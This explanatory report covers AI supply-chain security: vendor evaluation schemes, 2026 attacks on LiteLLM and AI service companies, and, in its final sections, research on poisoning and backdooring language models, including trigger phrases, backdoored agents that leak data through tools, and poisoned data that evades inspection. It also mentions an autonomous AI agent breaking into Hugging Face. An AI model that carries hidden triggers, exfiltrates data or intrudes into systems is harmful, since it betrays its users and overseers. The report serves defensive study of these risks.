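# Cybersecurity of AI supply chains and the security evaluation of AI component vendors

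## What are an AI supply chain and a security evaluation scheme?

An AI supply chain is the outside data, models, software, tools, services and hardware that go into an AI system, and the organisations that supply them. A security evaluation scheme is a published set of security requirements, with a procedure for checking an organisation or a product against them and announcing the result. Governments and industries set up these schemes so buyers can judge a supplier without inspecting it themselves. Most schemes were designed for ordinary office IT, and it is unclear how much a good result means when the supplier sells a model or a dataset.

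Faults pass down a supply chain from suppliers to their customers. A company can keep its own systems secure and still let in an intruder through a supplier's update, and a supplier with a thousand customers can pass the same fault to all of them.

Official and industry bodies divide the AI supply chain in different ways. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2025), guidance from Australia's cyber intelligence agency, divides it into data, models, software, infrastructure and hardware, and third-party services. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), from an industry group, divides it into data, model, application and infrastructure. Plexal and GCSCC's *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), by a British innovation company and a cybersecurity centre at Oxford University, describes five layers,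 from chips to the user's screen. The choice between these divisions matters little, and the parts are easier to follow in the order people make and combine them.

### From training data to chips

An imaginary company lets patients book hospital appointments online. It has bought a chat assistant that answers questions and makes, moves and cancels bookings. Several suppliers contributed to the assistant. It is built on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run because its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what a model does, are public. A contractor supplied a dataset of labelled conversations, and a fine-tuning firm used it to adapt the model to hospital bookings. An open-source gateway library carries messages between the booking website and the model. An agent tool lets the model read and change the appointment calendar, and a cloud host runs the whole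 system.

Training data comes first. Developers of large models gather much of it from the web with automated crawlers, and take the rest from data vendors, public collections and their own records. A person or a program then cleans the data and, for many purposes, labels it by marking each example with the right answer or marking the better of two answers. Developers often hand this work to contractors or crowdsourcing platforms. Plexal and GCSCC count outsourced labelling among the "grey zones" of the supply chain, where nobody clearly has control, because it can hide where the data came from and errors are hard to trace once a model has learned from them. The booking company's contractor may well have passed the conversations on to freelancers the company has never heard of.

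A developer trains a base model on such data. This is the most expensive step, and Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) point out in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* that only a small number of organisations take it. Everyone else starts from a finished model. Some download the weights from a model hub, a public site such as Hugging Face. Others never hold the weights and instead send requests over the internet to the model's provider, who can replace the model without asking them.

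Fine-tuning adapts the base model to a task with a much smaller dataset. The fine-tuning firm may change all the weights, or leave them unchanged and train a small add-on file called an adapter. An adapter works properly only with the exact base model the firm trained it for, yet no standard mechanism enforces the match. According to the Coalition for Secure AI, usually one team trains a model, another fine-tunes it and a third deploys it, and the weights sit in separate storage between these stages. That storage is also part of the supply chain, and an insider who can write to it could alter the weights for every application downstream.

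An AI system includes a great deal of ordinary software besides the model. Programmers build training code and applications on libraries that companies, universities and volunteers publish for free, and those libraries depend on other libraries. Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a reference set of 48 open-source projects, with at least one for each job in building and running an AI system, and included only projects for which they could document production use. The 48 projects directly require 4,664 packages, and the total rises to 11,508 when those packages' own dependencies are included. Each line of code that an operator chooses brings in nearly four more that the operator did not choose. A booking assistant would not need all 48 projects, but the count also leaves out the indirect dependencies of C and C++ components, which the researchers did not try to trace.

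Model-serving software, such as the open-source program vLLM, loads the weights onto the processors and answers requests. Before loading a model, operators often store its weights with less precision so that it runs faster and needs less memory. This produces a new file that behaves slightly differently from the original but often has the same name.

The gateway sits between applications and models and sends each request to the right model. To do so, it often holds the access keys for all the models, which makes it attractive to thieves. In early 2026, attackers published a tampered release of the gateway library LiteLLM that stole cloud credentials.

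Agent tools let a model act outside the conversation. The model writes a request in a fixed format, and the tool turns it into a call to another service and returns the answer to the model. In the booking assistant, that service is the appointment calendar, so a fault in the tool could cancel real appointments even if the model works correctly.

The bottom layer consists of the cloud host's machines and the chips inside them. The Australian Signals Directorate considers most of the risks here similar to those of conventional computing, though specialised AI processors have their own drivers and built-in software. Chip makers also supply other software. Nvidia, for example, publishes ready-made software environments for training and serving models. Cesarano and Monperrus note that when Nvidia patches one of these environments, the training jobs and live services that build on it change at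 the same time.

An expert can work out what a library or configuration file does by reading it, but nobody can reliably do this with a file of weights, because the behaviour comes from training and no human wrote it down.

### The buyer's problem

The booking company now has to decide whether the fine-tuning firm is safe to deal with. It can see the firm's website, prices and a demonstration, but not who has the passwords to the training machines or whether the keys of an engineer who left last spring still work. The other suppliers are no easier to judge, and each has suppliers of its own.

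Most organisations seem to have an incomplete view of their AI supply chains. In a survey of 18 people from 13 organisations, conducted for a workshop held by Plexal and GCSCC, 78% (about 14 people) said their organisation had only limited or partial visibility of its AI supply chain, and 28% (about five) said it had changed vendors because of trust or compliance problems. The sample is too small for these figures to be more than an illustration, but people who attend a workshop on AI supply chains presumably know theirs better than most.

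The standard advice is to ask vendors about their security. The Australian Signals Directorate tells organisations to review each vendor's security practices, vulnerability handling and track record, and to write security terms into the contract, such as a right to audit the vendor or a limit on training with the customer's data. A bank can do this, but a small booking company that sends a vendor questions has few ways to check the replies.

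The same advice is harder on suppliers. The *Interim Report Released on Discussions to Establish a Cybersecurity Measures Evaluation System* (2025), from Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), gives two reasons for planning METI's own scheme. Suppliers face different security standards from different clients, and clients struggle to tell whether their suppliers take appropriate measures. Kudo, Konno and Inukai (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, a guide for lawyers, call the burden on suppliers excessive, especially for small and medium-sized firms. If the fine-tuning firm has forty customers, it may receive forty differently worded questionnaires about the same backups, and filling them in takes time it could spend on the backups themselves. A firm that has invested in security also has no cheap way to prove it, so it can hardly charge more for it.

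A shared scheme replaces the forty questionnaires with one assessment whose result every customer can read. Under the Japanese plan, the buyer states in the contract which level it expects, urges the supplier to reach it and checks that it has. This saves the supplier work only if buyers accept the certificate in place of their own questionnaires. If they demand both, the supplier is worse off than before.

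### What a scheme consists of

The fullest official list of a scheme's parts is in the EU's Cybersecurity Act, the law under which the EU creates certification schemes. Article 54 of the consolidated text (European Union, 2025) lists 22 elements, some of which apply only where relevant. A buyer can judge how far to trust a certificate from six things: the scheme's requirements, scope, tiers, assessor, period of validity and public register.

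The requirements are the measures a supplier must have in place, such as cancelling the accounts of departing staff or installing urgent updates within a set time. They mean little without the scope, which is the systems, sites or products that the assessment covers. If the fine-tuning firm has a genuine certificate that covers only its head office, but its training machines are in a rented data centre elsewhere, the certificate has almost no bearing on the security of the booking assistant.

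Many schemes have tiers that differ in what they require and how strictly they check it. The EU's three tiers differ by the attacker that the supplier should be able to withstand. The "basic" tier aims to minimise known basic risks, and the assessor must at least review the technical documentation. The "substantial" tier covers attackers with limited skills and resources, and the assessor also looks for publicly known vulnerabilities and tests whether the security functions work. The "high" tier covers state-of-the-art attacks by people with significant skills and resources, and the assessor must also try to break in, which is called penetration testing. A higher tier can therefore mean that the supplier does more, that somebody has checked it more strictly, or both, and buyers should find out which.

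A security evaluation depends on who carries it out as well as what they check. Suppliers can examine themselves (self-assessment), sometimes with a qualified expert to confirm the answers, or be examined by an outside body that the scheme has approved (third-party assessment). EU law permits self-assessment only for low-risk products and services at the "basic" tier. It also bars outside assessors from selling consultancy that could compromise their judgement, and the pay of their senior managers and assessment staff may not depend on the number of assessments they carry out or the results.

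An assessment describes a supplier's security only at the time it was carried out. METI's *サプライチェーン強化に向けたセキュリティ対策評価制度（SCS評価制度）の概要* (2025), a one-page outline of the Japanese scheme, states that the result shows whether a company met the standard when it obtained or renewed its stars, and does not guarantee complete security. Schemes therefore set a period of validity, after which the supplier must be assessed again. A longer period costs the supplier less but gives the buyer less current information. To cover the time between assessments, EU law requires certificate holders to report vulnerabilities found later that may affect their compliance, and requires each scheme to have rules for monitoring.

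Finally, a scheme needs a public register of results. Each EU scheme must have a policy for disclosing which certificates assessors have issued, amended or withdrawn. Without a register, the booking company would have only the PDF the supplier sent and couldn't tell whether the certificate had since been withdrawn.

### Rating a company and testing a product

Certificates for companies and certificates for products look similar, and buyers easily confuse them. To rate a company, an assessor looks at how it runs its own computers, including who can log in, how quickly it installs updates, and what it does after a break-in. METI's supplier scheme covers only this kind of company IT. METI says its stars are not a "rating" because they are meant to show whether a supplier has the measures an order requires, but they are a rating in the ordinary sense of the word. To test a product, an assessor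 examines the product itself. EU law currently provides for certificates of this second kind, which cover products, services and processes. Japan also has a star label for products, in a separate scheme for internet-connected devices, so a Japanese star can refer to either a company or a device. According to the IoT M2M Council's *Japan launches IoT cyber label scheme*, applications for the device scheme's one-star level opened at the end of March 2025.

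If the fine-tuning firm has an excellent company rating, a thief is perhaps less likely to get into its network. But the rating gives the booking company almost no evidence about whether the contractor's conversations contained harmful examples, because nobody examined the model. If a laboratory has tested and passed the model, the result applies only to that file, which someone could swap a week later if the firm is careless with its passwords. A buyer would therefore like both kinds of evidence. According to TechInformed's *EU Cybersecurity Act revamp aims to phase out high risk suppliers*, the European Commission's January 2026 proposal to revise the Cybersecurity Act would allow certificates for "the cyber posture of entities", meaning whole organisations, as well as for products and services.

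### Chip shortages and government bans

The phrase "supply chain risk" also has two other common uses. The first, long established in industry, is the risk that goods will not arrive. If the cloud host cannot get enough processors, the booking assistant becomes slow or expensive, but the patients' messages are not exposed. This risk overlaps with security only when an attack stops the goods. Plexal and GCSCC give the example of the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC, which ransomware reached through an outside IT provider in 2018.

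Governments use the phrase "supply chain risk" when they exclude a supplier. In February 2026 the Trump administration designated Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, a supply chain risk, in a dispute in which the company had raised concerns about mass surveillance and autonomous armed drones. In August a judge in California ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*), but in September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different rule by two votes to one (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will likely rehear the case. The appeals court's majority accepted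 the Pentagon's fear that Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not perform tasks the Pentagon considers authorised. Because that fear concerns the supplier's intentions, a certificate for good passwords and prompt updates could not have settled it.

In Europe, the Commission's January proposal covers both matters. It would create the certificates for whole organisations, and it would also have let the Commission designate entire countries as cybersecurity risks, opening the way to excluding their suppliers from essential infrastructure. According to Kitson (2026), in *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China as cyber security*, member states have reportedly dropped the country designations for fear of Chinese retaliation, but the power to ban equipment from individual companies remains. A supplier could therefore hold a European certificate for its defences and still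 be excluded because of its ties to a foreign government.

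## How have attackers reached AI users through their suppliers?

The best-documented attacks on AI users through their suppliers have depended on poorly protected passwords and access keys. Attackers used stolen keys to put malware into LiteLLM, an open-source gateway library, twice in 2026. The October attack began with a key that LiteLLM's developers knew they had exposed but never cancelled.

### March 2026: a tampered security scanner

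LiteLLM's developers publish the library on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public site where programmers download Python software. In March they still published there using a secret token, which works like a password. Anyone who had the token could release anything under LiteLLM's name.

The attackers reached LiteLLM through Trivy, an open-source scanner from Aqua Security that searches software for known vulnerabilities. LiteLLM ran Trivy in its release pipeline, the automated system that builds and publishes new versions. According to Akamai (2026), a cloud and security company, the attackers stole an access token through a badly configured workflow in Trivy's code repository and reportedly used it three weeks later, on 19 March. LiteLLM's pipeline then automatically installed a tampered copy of Trivy, as SC Media recounts in *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations*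 (2026), and LiteLLM's publishing token leaked. On 24 March the attackers released two malicious versions of LiteLLM. LiteLLM (2026) named Trivy as the likely origin in its notice that day.

Datadog Security Labs, the research arm of a monitoring company, points out that these releases belonged to the real project and were not fakes with a similar name, so a programmer who carefully checked the spelling would still have installed the malware.

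The malware collected passwords and keys from each computer and sent them to the attackers. Engineers soon discovered it because it disrupted their systems. According to Trend Micro, a security company, production systems began to fail as processors ran at full load and programs ran out of memory, and engineers traced the error messages to LiteLLM. Malware that caused less disruption might have stayed hidden much longer.

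Accounts differ on how long the files were available. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, with the first user report after 1 hour and 19 minutes, and more than 119,000 downloads. SC Media gives 40 minutes. Willison's *LiteLLM Hack* (2026) cites Daniel Hnyk's count of 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. That is about 1,000 downloads a minute, compared with about 800 for PyPI, so the two disagree mostly about how long the files were available. PyPI's times are the better evidence because it runs the site and took the files down itself.

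One affected company can account for hundreds of downloads, because automated systems often fetch a library again every time they build a program. Whether a system received the malware depended largely on "pinning", which means fixing the exact version of a library that a program may use. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installations took the newest version. Hnyk found 2,337 other packages that depended on LiteLLM, 88% of which had no pin that would have kept out the malicious versions. People who ran LiteLLM's official container image, a ready-to-run bundle of the program and everything it needs, escaped the malware because LiteLLM had pinned the contents. The imaginary booking company would also have escaped it if it had pinned its gateway to February's version.

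PyPI now advises programmers to have their tools ignore any release newer than a set age, such as three days. A three-day delay would have kept out both of the year's malicious LiteLLM releases, but it also holds back urgent security fixes unless the programmer makes an exception for them.

The harm is harder to measure than the downloads. In August the security firm CloudSEK estimated that the attack had exposed secrets from more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 automated build pipelines. TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data* lists Cisco, Samsung, Amazon Web Services and the London Stock Exchange Group among them. But CloudSEK reconstructed these figures and says they need independent verification, so a listed company has not necessarily been broken into. Kevin Beaumont, an independent researcher, tested some of the stolen keys and found that some still worked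 nearly five months after the attack, although the organisation concerned insisted that it had replaced them.

A group called TeamPCP claimed responsibility for the attack, according to OX Security's *LiteLLM PyPI Malware Steals Cloud, Crypto, Slack, and Discord Keys*. *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia* (Krebs, 2026) also attributes the attack to the group, which first drew notice in late 2025 and has since put malicious code into hundreds of open-source tools and extorted victims. Malware in one popular tool steals the credentials that other programmers use to publish their own tools, which lets the group tamper with those too. In May, TeamPCP claimed to have compromised at least 3,800 code repositories at GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where many open-source projects keep their code, after a GitHub developer installed a tampered extension. The group also ran a contest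 with a $1,000 prize and scored contestants by the download counts of the packages they had compromised.

On 27 August, Australian police announced a combined 14 charges against two men, aged 21 and 23, whom they accuse of taking part in the group, as Vicens reports in *Australian police arrest two men accused of widespread open-source software hacking* (2026). Krebs quotes Austin Larsen, a Google analyst, who describes TeamPCP as a "peer community" of skilled individuals rather than a structured crew, so the two arrests may not end the attacks.

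### October 2026: a key nobody cancelled

After March, LiteLLM brought in the security firm Veria Labs to audit the gateway and began paying outsiders who reported serious flaws. It also adopted PyPI's Trusted Publishers system, which replaces the long-lived publishing token with one that expires quickly, so a stolen token is much less useful. But the official pipeline could still publish, and an attacker took control of it in October.

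Wang (2026) describes the attack on behalf of the maintainers in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*. On 27 May, someone added a configuration file to a public LiteLLM repository. The file contained the master key to the company's Agent Platform, an experimental system in which AI agents propose code changes. The team soon noticed, overwrote the file and listed the exposed keys for cancellation, but the master key stayed valid for another four and a half months.

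On 10 October the attacker used it to enter the Agent Platform and found a GitHub token there. The agents needed a token to submit their proposals, and one with limited permissions would have been enough, but LiteLLM had given them a token from the account that owned its whole GitHub organisation. This token gave the attacker an owner's powers over every repository and bypassed the extra login check that GitHub requires before sensitive changes.

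The attacker used these powers that evening to run workflows that collected more secrets, including two engineers' tokens. According to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026), the attacker deleted the records of those runs minutes later. On other internal systems, the attacker looked mainly for keys to AI models.

The attacker targeted the release pipeline on 21 October. They first tried to get a change through the normal approval process and, when that failed, used the owner's token to turn off the restrictions. The change made the pipeline fetch its source code from a repository under the name "Berri-AI" instead of the genuine "BerriAI".

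Normally, an engineer starts a LiteLLM release and a special account, locked to a physical device in the company's office, must approve it. Earlier that week, LiteLLM had relaxed this rule to publish fixes faster, so any engineer could start a release and any other could approve it. The attacker had two engineers' tokens and used one for each step. Wang adds that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the rule anyway, and thinks they used the engineers' tokens to avoid suspicious log entries.

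LiteLLM wrote in its first notice about the attack that the attacker "had to compromise multiple independent security controls". The controls seem to have been hardly independent, because anyone who held the owner's token could override those on both the repository and the release. LiteLLM later added that some of what it believed in that notice was inaccurate or incomplete.

Version 1.107.0 appeared on PyPI at 11:39 UTC, and the container images followed seven minutes later. LiteLLM's pipeline had built and signed the release as usual, so the signature confirmed only that it came from LiteLLM's system. Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the security company Upwind, reported the attack at 12:06. The maintainers learned of it shortly before 13:00, which was before 6 a.m. in California. The malware was available on PyPI for 1 hour and 44 minutes, until PyPI froze the release at 13:23. The container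 images stayed up for just over two and a half hours, until 14:20, because LiteLLM first had to wake the people who could remove them.

Microsoft's researchers then analyzed the malware and found that it ran whenever Python started on an infected computer, even for a program unrelated to LiteLLM (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise*, 2026; Martin, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, 2026). *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the malware took cloud credentials, passwords saved in browsers and the keys to AI providers that the gateway kept in its database.

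Martin cites an estimate by the security company Wiz of about 49,000 downloads. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was trying stolen logins for Amazon's cloud service to see which AI models the logins gave access to. Wiz recognised the pattern as "LLMjacking", in which criminals run AI models on somebody else's account at the owner's expense. In other cases from 2026, Google's investigators saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a day, and totals of up to $1 million at some organisations before the access was cut off.

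By 26 October no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach through the October release, and nobody had identified the attacker. LiteLLM says customers on its private enterprise edition were not affected.

### Break-ins at companies that serve AI users

Attackers can also reach AI users by breaking into a company that holds their data or keys, without tampering with anything the users install. Fireworks AI, a Californian company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers, suffered two break-ins in October 2026. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that the company discovered the first on 6 October. A financially motivated criminal group had stolen billing information, as well as passwords and keys that programs use to reach other systems. Fireworks says this affected a "limited number of customer accounts".

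The later break-in came through one of Fireworks' own suppliers, a cloud company that hosted its research machines. Criminals attacked the cloud company on 23 October and used it the next day to reach those machines and run their own job. This time they accessed datasets and other AI-related data, as well as invoices and payment records.

Some of the harm reached customers of Fireworks' customers. The digital workspace company Notion used Fireworks to run open-weight models inside its product and to sort data for its Insights feature. Notion heard of the incident on 2 November, disconnected its systems and deleted its data at Fireworks. Four days later, Fireworks told Notion that the attackers might have accessed customer data. A business that used Notion had probably never heard of Fireworks or the company that hosted Fireworks' research machines.

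Braintrust, which supplies tools for evaluating AI applications, kept its customers' keys to AI providers so that it could run tests for them. SecurityWeek reports that after a break-in at Braintrust, at least one customer was affected and three others saw suspicious spikes in their AI usage. Braintrust told customers to delete the keys they had stored with it and create new ones.

The harm was milder in November 2025, when intruders broke into Mixpanel, an analytics company that recorded how people used OpenAI's website for developers. OpenAI said the leaked data may have included names, email addresses, approximate locations, and browser and operating system details. The hackers obtained no prompts or payment details, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), but OpenAI warned that they could use the other data to write convincing fraudulent emails. OpenAI removed Mixpanel from its systems. Mercor,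 which supplies training data to AI developers, also lost a customer, Meta, after a breach (Dina, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, 2026).

Model hubs are a target too. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face's internal systems and accessed some datasets and credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign of tampering with the public models.

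### Harmful packages and agent skills

Like LiteLLM, the genuine Python library that programs use to call the French company Mistral AI's models carried malware in 2026. On 11 May attackers published malicious versions of the library, one other Python package and more than 170 JavaScript packages. According to LiteLLM, the malware in the Mistral library ran as soon as a program loaded it. LiteLLM's own gateway was unaffected because it contacts Mistral without the library. LiteLLM does not estimate how many computers ran the malicious version. Researchers called the attack "Mini Shai-Hulud", apparently after Shai-Hulud, a self-spreading program that TeamPCP used. Krebs reports that Shai-Hulud added malicious code to the packages of developers whose credentials had been stolen. The attackers probably compromised the Mistral library in the same way.

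Agent skills are a newer route for attackers. A skill is a set of instructions, often with small programs attached, that an AI agent loads to carry out a task. People share skills much as they share software libraries. TechRadar has reported a family of malicious skills with 1.7 million downloads. That is about fourteen times PyPI's figure for LiteLLM in March, but a skill download is even weaker evidence of harm than a package download, because an agent may never use the skill. TechRadar also reported that a tool for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had been downloaded more than 29,000 times and was linked to an attack that stole login tokens.

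### What failed

Six of these cases are documented well enough to compare, if the two break-ins at Fireworks count as one.

| Case | How the attackers got in | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Tampered scanner leaked the publishing token | Stolen credentials |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Exposed master key still worked | Stolen credentials, with a look-alike repository name |
| Mistral AI library, May 2026 | Malicious version of the genuine package | Probably stolen credentials |
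| Fireworks AI, October 2026 | Later break-in came through a cloud host | Company security, exact fault unclear |
| Braintrust | Break-in at the company | Company security, exact fault unclear |
| Mixpanel, November 2025 | Break-in at the company | Company security, exact fault unclear |

Ordinary security failures, rather than weaknesses peculiar to AI, appear to explain all six cases. This is firmly established only for the two LiteLLM attacks, whose causes are known in detail. It is very likely true of the Mistral case as well. For the other three, the conclusion rests on the absence of any reported weakness in a model or dataset.

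The October attack on LiteLLM comes closest to an exception, because the stolen token sat in a system for AI agents. But LiteLLM's mistake was an old one. It had given an experimental program an owner's permissions, and an ordinary script with the same token would have been just as dangerous. People are giving agents access to more of their accounts, so mistakes like this may well become common.

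AI made more difference to what the thieves wanted. Criminals can profit from a stolen language model key within hours by using it or reselling the access. Companies such as LiteLLM and Braintrust are therefore likely to attract thieves, even if they are small, because their products keep many of these keys in one place.

None of the six cases relied on an unsafe file format. Some formats for model weights can carry code that runs when someone loads the file, so a malicious model on a hub could attack any computer that opens it. None relied on a poisoned artefact either, such as a dataset with planted harmful examples. A look-alike name had only a secondary role, helping to disguise the change to LiteLLM's pipeline.

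These six cases are not a representative sample of publicly known attacks, which are themselves not representative of all attacks. PyPI says that most of the malware on its site arrives in new packages, many with names that imitate those of popular packages. These presumably get little attention because each reaches few people, whereas a tampered version of LiteLLM makes the news. Attacks on open-source projects also leave public traces that outsiders can study, while a private company can often keep the details of a break-in private.

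The sample probably undercounts attacks on models and data more than other attacks. Users noticed the March malware because their servers crashed, and Braintrust's customers could see their AI usage jump. But a model trained on poisoned data can run normally for months and give a wrong answer only when a particular phrase appears. Its owner may well mistake that answer for an ordinary error.

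## What can be wrong with a model or dataset that ordinary software checks do not show?

A model can pass every test its buyer runs and still misbehave when a particular phrase appears in its input. Ordinary software checks rarely reveal this fault because they look for errors in code, while the fault lies in what the model learned from its training data.

Ordinary software checks catch some malicious models. Cesarano and Monperrus write that in February 2024 researchers found about a hundred models on Hugging Face that ran malicious code on any computer that loaded them. A scanner can recognise such code because it consists of instructions, like any other malware.

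Weights contain no instructions for a reviewer to read. Suppose someone at the fine-tuning firm wanted the booking assistant to cancel a patient's appointment whenever a message contained the words "blue heron". In source code this rule would take one line, and a reviewer who looked at every use of the cancel function would find it. In a model, no single number corresponds to the rule. The model turns each word into a list of numbers and multiplies it by one large table of weights after another, so a great many weights contribute a little to each answer. Comparing the file with an earlier version helps little, because fine-tuning can change almost every weight slightly, and a reviewer can't tell the harmful changes from the harmless ones by looking at them.

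People can read a dataset, but rarely all of it. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory identified 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a collection of five billion samples that developers had already used to train image generators. Poisoned examples can be harder to recognise than those images, because they can look ordinary even to someone who opens them.

### Poisoning and backdoors

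Data poisoning means placing harmful examples in training data to change how the resulting model behaves. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) treats backdoors as a special case of data poisoning. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In research, poisoned data is the most common way to plant a backdoor, but an attacker who controls the model itself can also edit its weights directly or build the backdoor into its architecture.

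Two numbers describe a backdoor: clean accuracy, the share of normal inputs that the model handles correctly, and attack success rate, the share of inputs with the trigger on which it does what the attacker wants. A buyer's acceptance test measures only clean accuracy. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, for example, Khilar (2026) trained small language models to name capital cities and to ignore wrong suggestions from the user. In the poisoned versions, some training questions began with a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:" and had answers that agreed with the user's wrong suggestion. The finished models answered about 88% of normal questions correctly, as a clean model would, and followed the wrong suggestion almost every time the phrase appeared.

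Research on such backdoors began with image recognition. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a network to read handwritten digits and added training images with one bright pixel in the corner and a wrong label. On normal images, the error rate rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and in some versions it fell. On images with the pixel, the network output the attacker's chosen digit more than 99.9% of the time.

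Gu and his colleagues then tested US traffic signs, using a sticker about the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. The backdoored networks averaged 87 to 90% accuracy on normal images, depending on the sticker, compared with 90% for a network without a backdoor. They misclassified 90 to 94% of stop signs with a sticker as speed-limit signs. The researchers also retrained a backdoored network on clean pictures of Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting buyer might. It scored 74.9% on normal Swedish signs, slightly better than a network without a backdoor, but 61.6% when the sticker was present. Part of the backdoor had survived, so a firm that fine-tunes a backdoored base model can pass on the backdoor without knowing it.

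### How likely random tests are to find a trigger

Suppose each random test contains the trigger with probability p. One test misses it with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one test finds it is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a small model may have a vocabulary of about 50,000. If the trigger is three exact tokens at a fixed position, the chance that a random test contains it is 1 in 50,000³, or 8 × 10⁻¹⁵. A million tests would have about an 8 in a billion chance of finding it. For an even chance, the tester would need about 87 trillion tests, which would take roughly 2,700 years at a thousand tests a second.

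Testers are much more likely to set off a looser trigger by chance. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes backdoored agents that leak data through their tools when certain meaningful words appear in a query. The attack worked on more than 94% of triggered queries, and the models lost less than 1% of their score on a standard test. But two-word triggers went off by accident on 0.2 to 0.3% of ordinary queries. At 0.3%, a thousand ordinary queries would have a 95% chance of setting off the backdoor at least once. To notice the leak, the tester would have to record what the agent sends out as well as what it answers.

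Detectors do better than random tests, partly because phrases other than the attacker's often work too. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that alternative words also set off harmful answers, and that the position of the trigger hardly mattered. These extra triggers alone would not make random testing effective. If a thousand variants worked at any of a hundred positions, p, the chance that a single random test finds a working trigger, would be 100,000 times larger, but a million tests would still have only a 0.08% chance of finding one.

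Most of the advantage comes from looking inside the model. With the weights, a detector can calculate which small change to an input would push the output further towards misbehaviour, make that change and repeat. This method, called trigger inversion, avoids having to test every possible trigger. Models also memorise some of their training data, and a detector can get a model to repeat memorised text that may include the trigger.

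### How much poisoned data an attacker needs

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested the long-held assumption that an attacker must control some percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. In this joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. The largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each training set. Each document contained the opening of an ordinary text, followed by a trigger and several hundred random tokens.

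With 250 poisoned documents in the training data, models of every size tested learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally without it, but none did with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data. The same pattern held when the team fine-tuned finished models to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success.

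A spot check is therefore a weak defence. If 250 of 100 million documents were poisoned, an inspector who read 10,000 at random would have about a 2.5% chance of seeing even one poisoned document, using the formula above.

The experiment shows that planting a backdoor is easy, but not that the backdoor would reach users. The backdoors produced gibberish, which is less serious than theft, and Souly and her colleagues did not test whether they would survive the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Continued training on clean text slowly weakened a related backdoor. But *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme, describes an experiment in which poisoning 0.1% of the training data still had measurable effects after assistant training for three of four attacks. In another experiment,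 safety training failed to remove backdoors and sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely.

### Data that passes inspection

A buyer might test a dataset by training a small model on it and looking for bad behaviour. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that this test can miss poisoned data, because some poisoned data has no effect until somebody adds clean data to it.

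In their main experiment, the researchers told a language model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. They kept only replies that were lists of numbers, so no example contained a German word. A second copy of the model, trained on 5,000 of these lists, never answered in German. They then added 100,000 similar lists, which the original model had written for other users without the German instruction. The model trained on this mixture answered in German for 72% of the prompts that mentioned Michael and for none of the others.

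Clarke and his colleagues think the clean lists settle an ambiguity. In the poisoned data, the number task and the name Michael always appear together, and training links the German habit to the task, which is the more prominent of the two. The clean lists show the same task without German, so only the name is left to explain it. They express this in a simple statistical model, in which the share of the habit that passes to the new model is

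L = 1 / (1 + b/P + b/(a + qC)).

P and C are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants represent how hard it is for training to link the habit to the task (a) and to the name (b). The researchers set a = 50 and b = 1,500 for illustration. With these values, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises this to 76%, while adding unrelated ones leaves it at 3%. Because the constants are only illustrative, the closeness of 76% to the measured 72% is not evidence for the model, but the formula shows why more clean data can make the problem worse.

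The effect also occurred with harmful behaviour, though more weakly. The researchers trained a model on examples of cheating on a graded task, each paired with an instruction that asked only for a passing grade. After training, 6.7% of its answers to unrelated questions under that instruction were harmful or otherwise misaligned, up from 4.3%. When four-fifths of the examples in a training set of the same size were clean, the figure rose to 15.7%. Under an ordinary instruction, it stayed at 4.5%.

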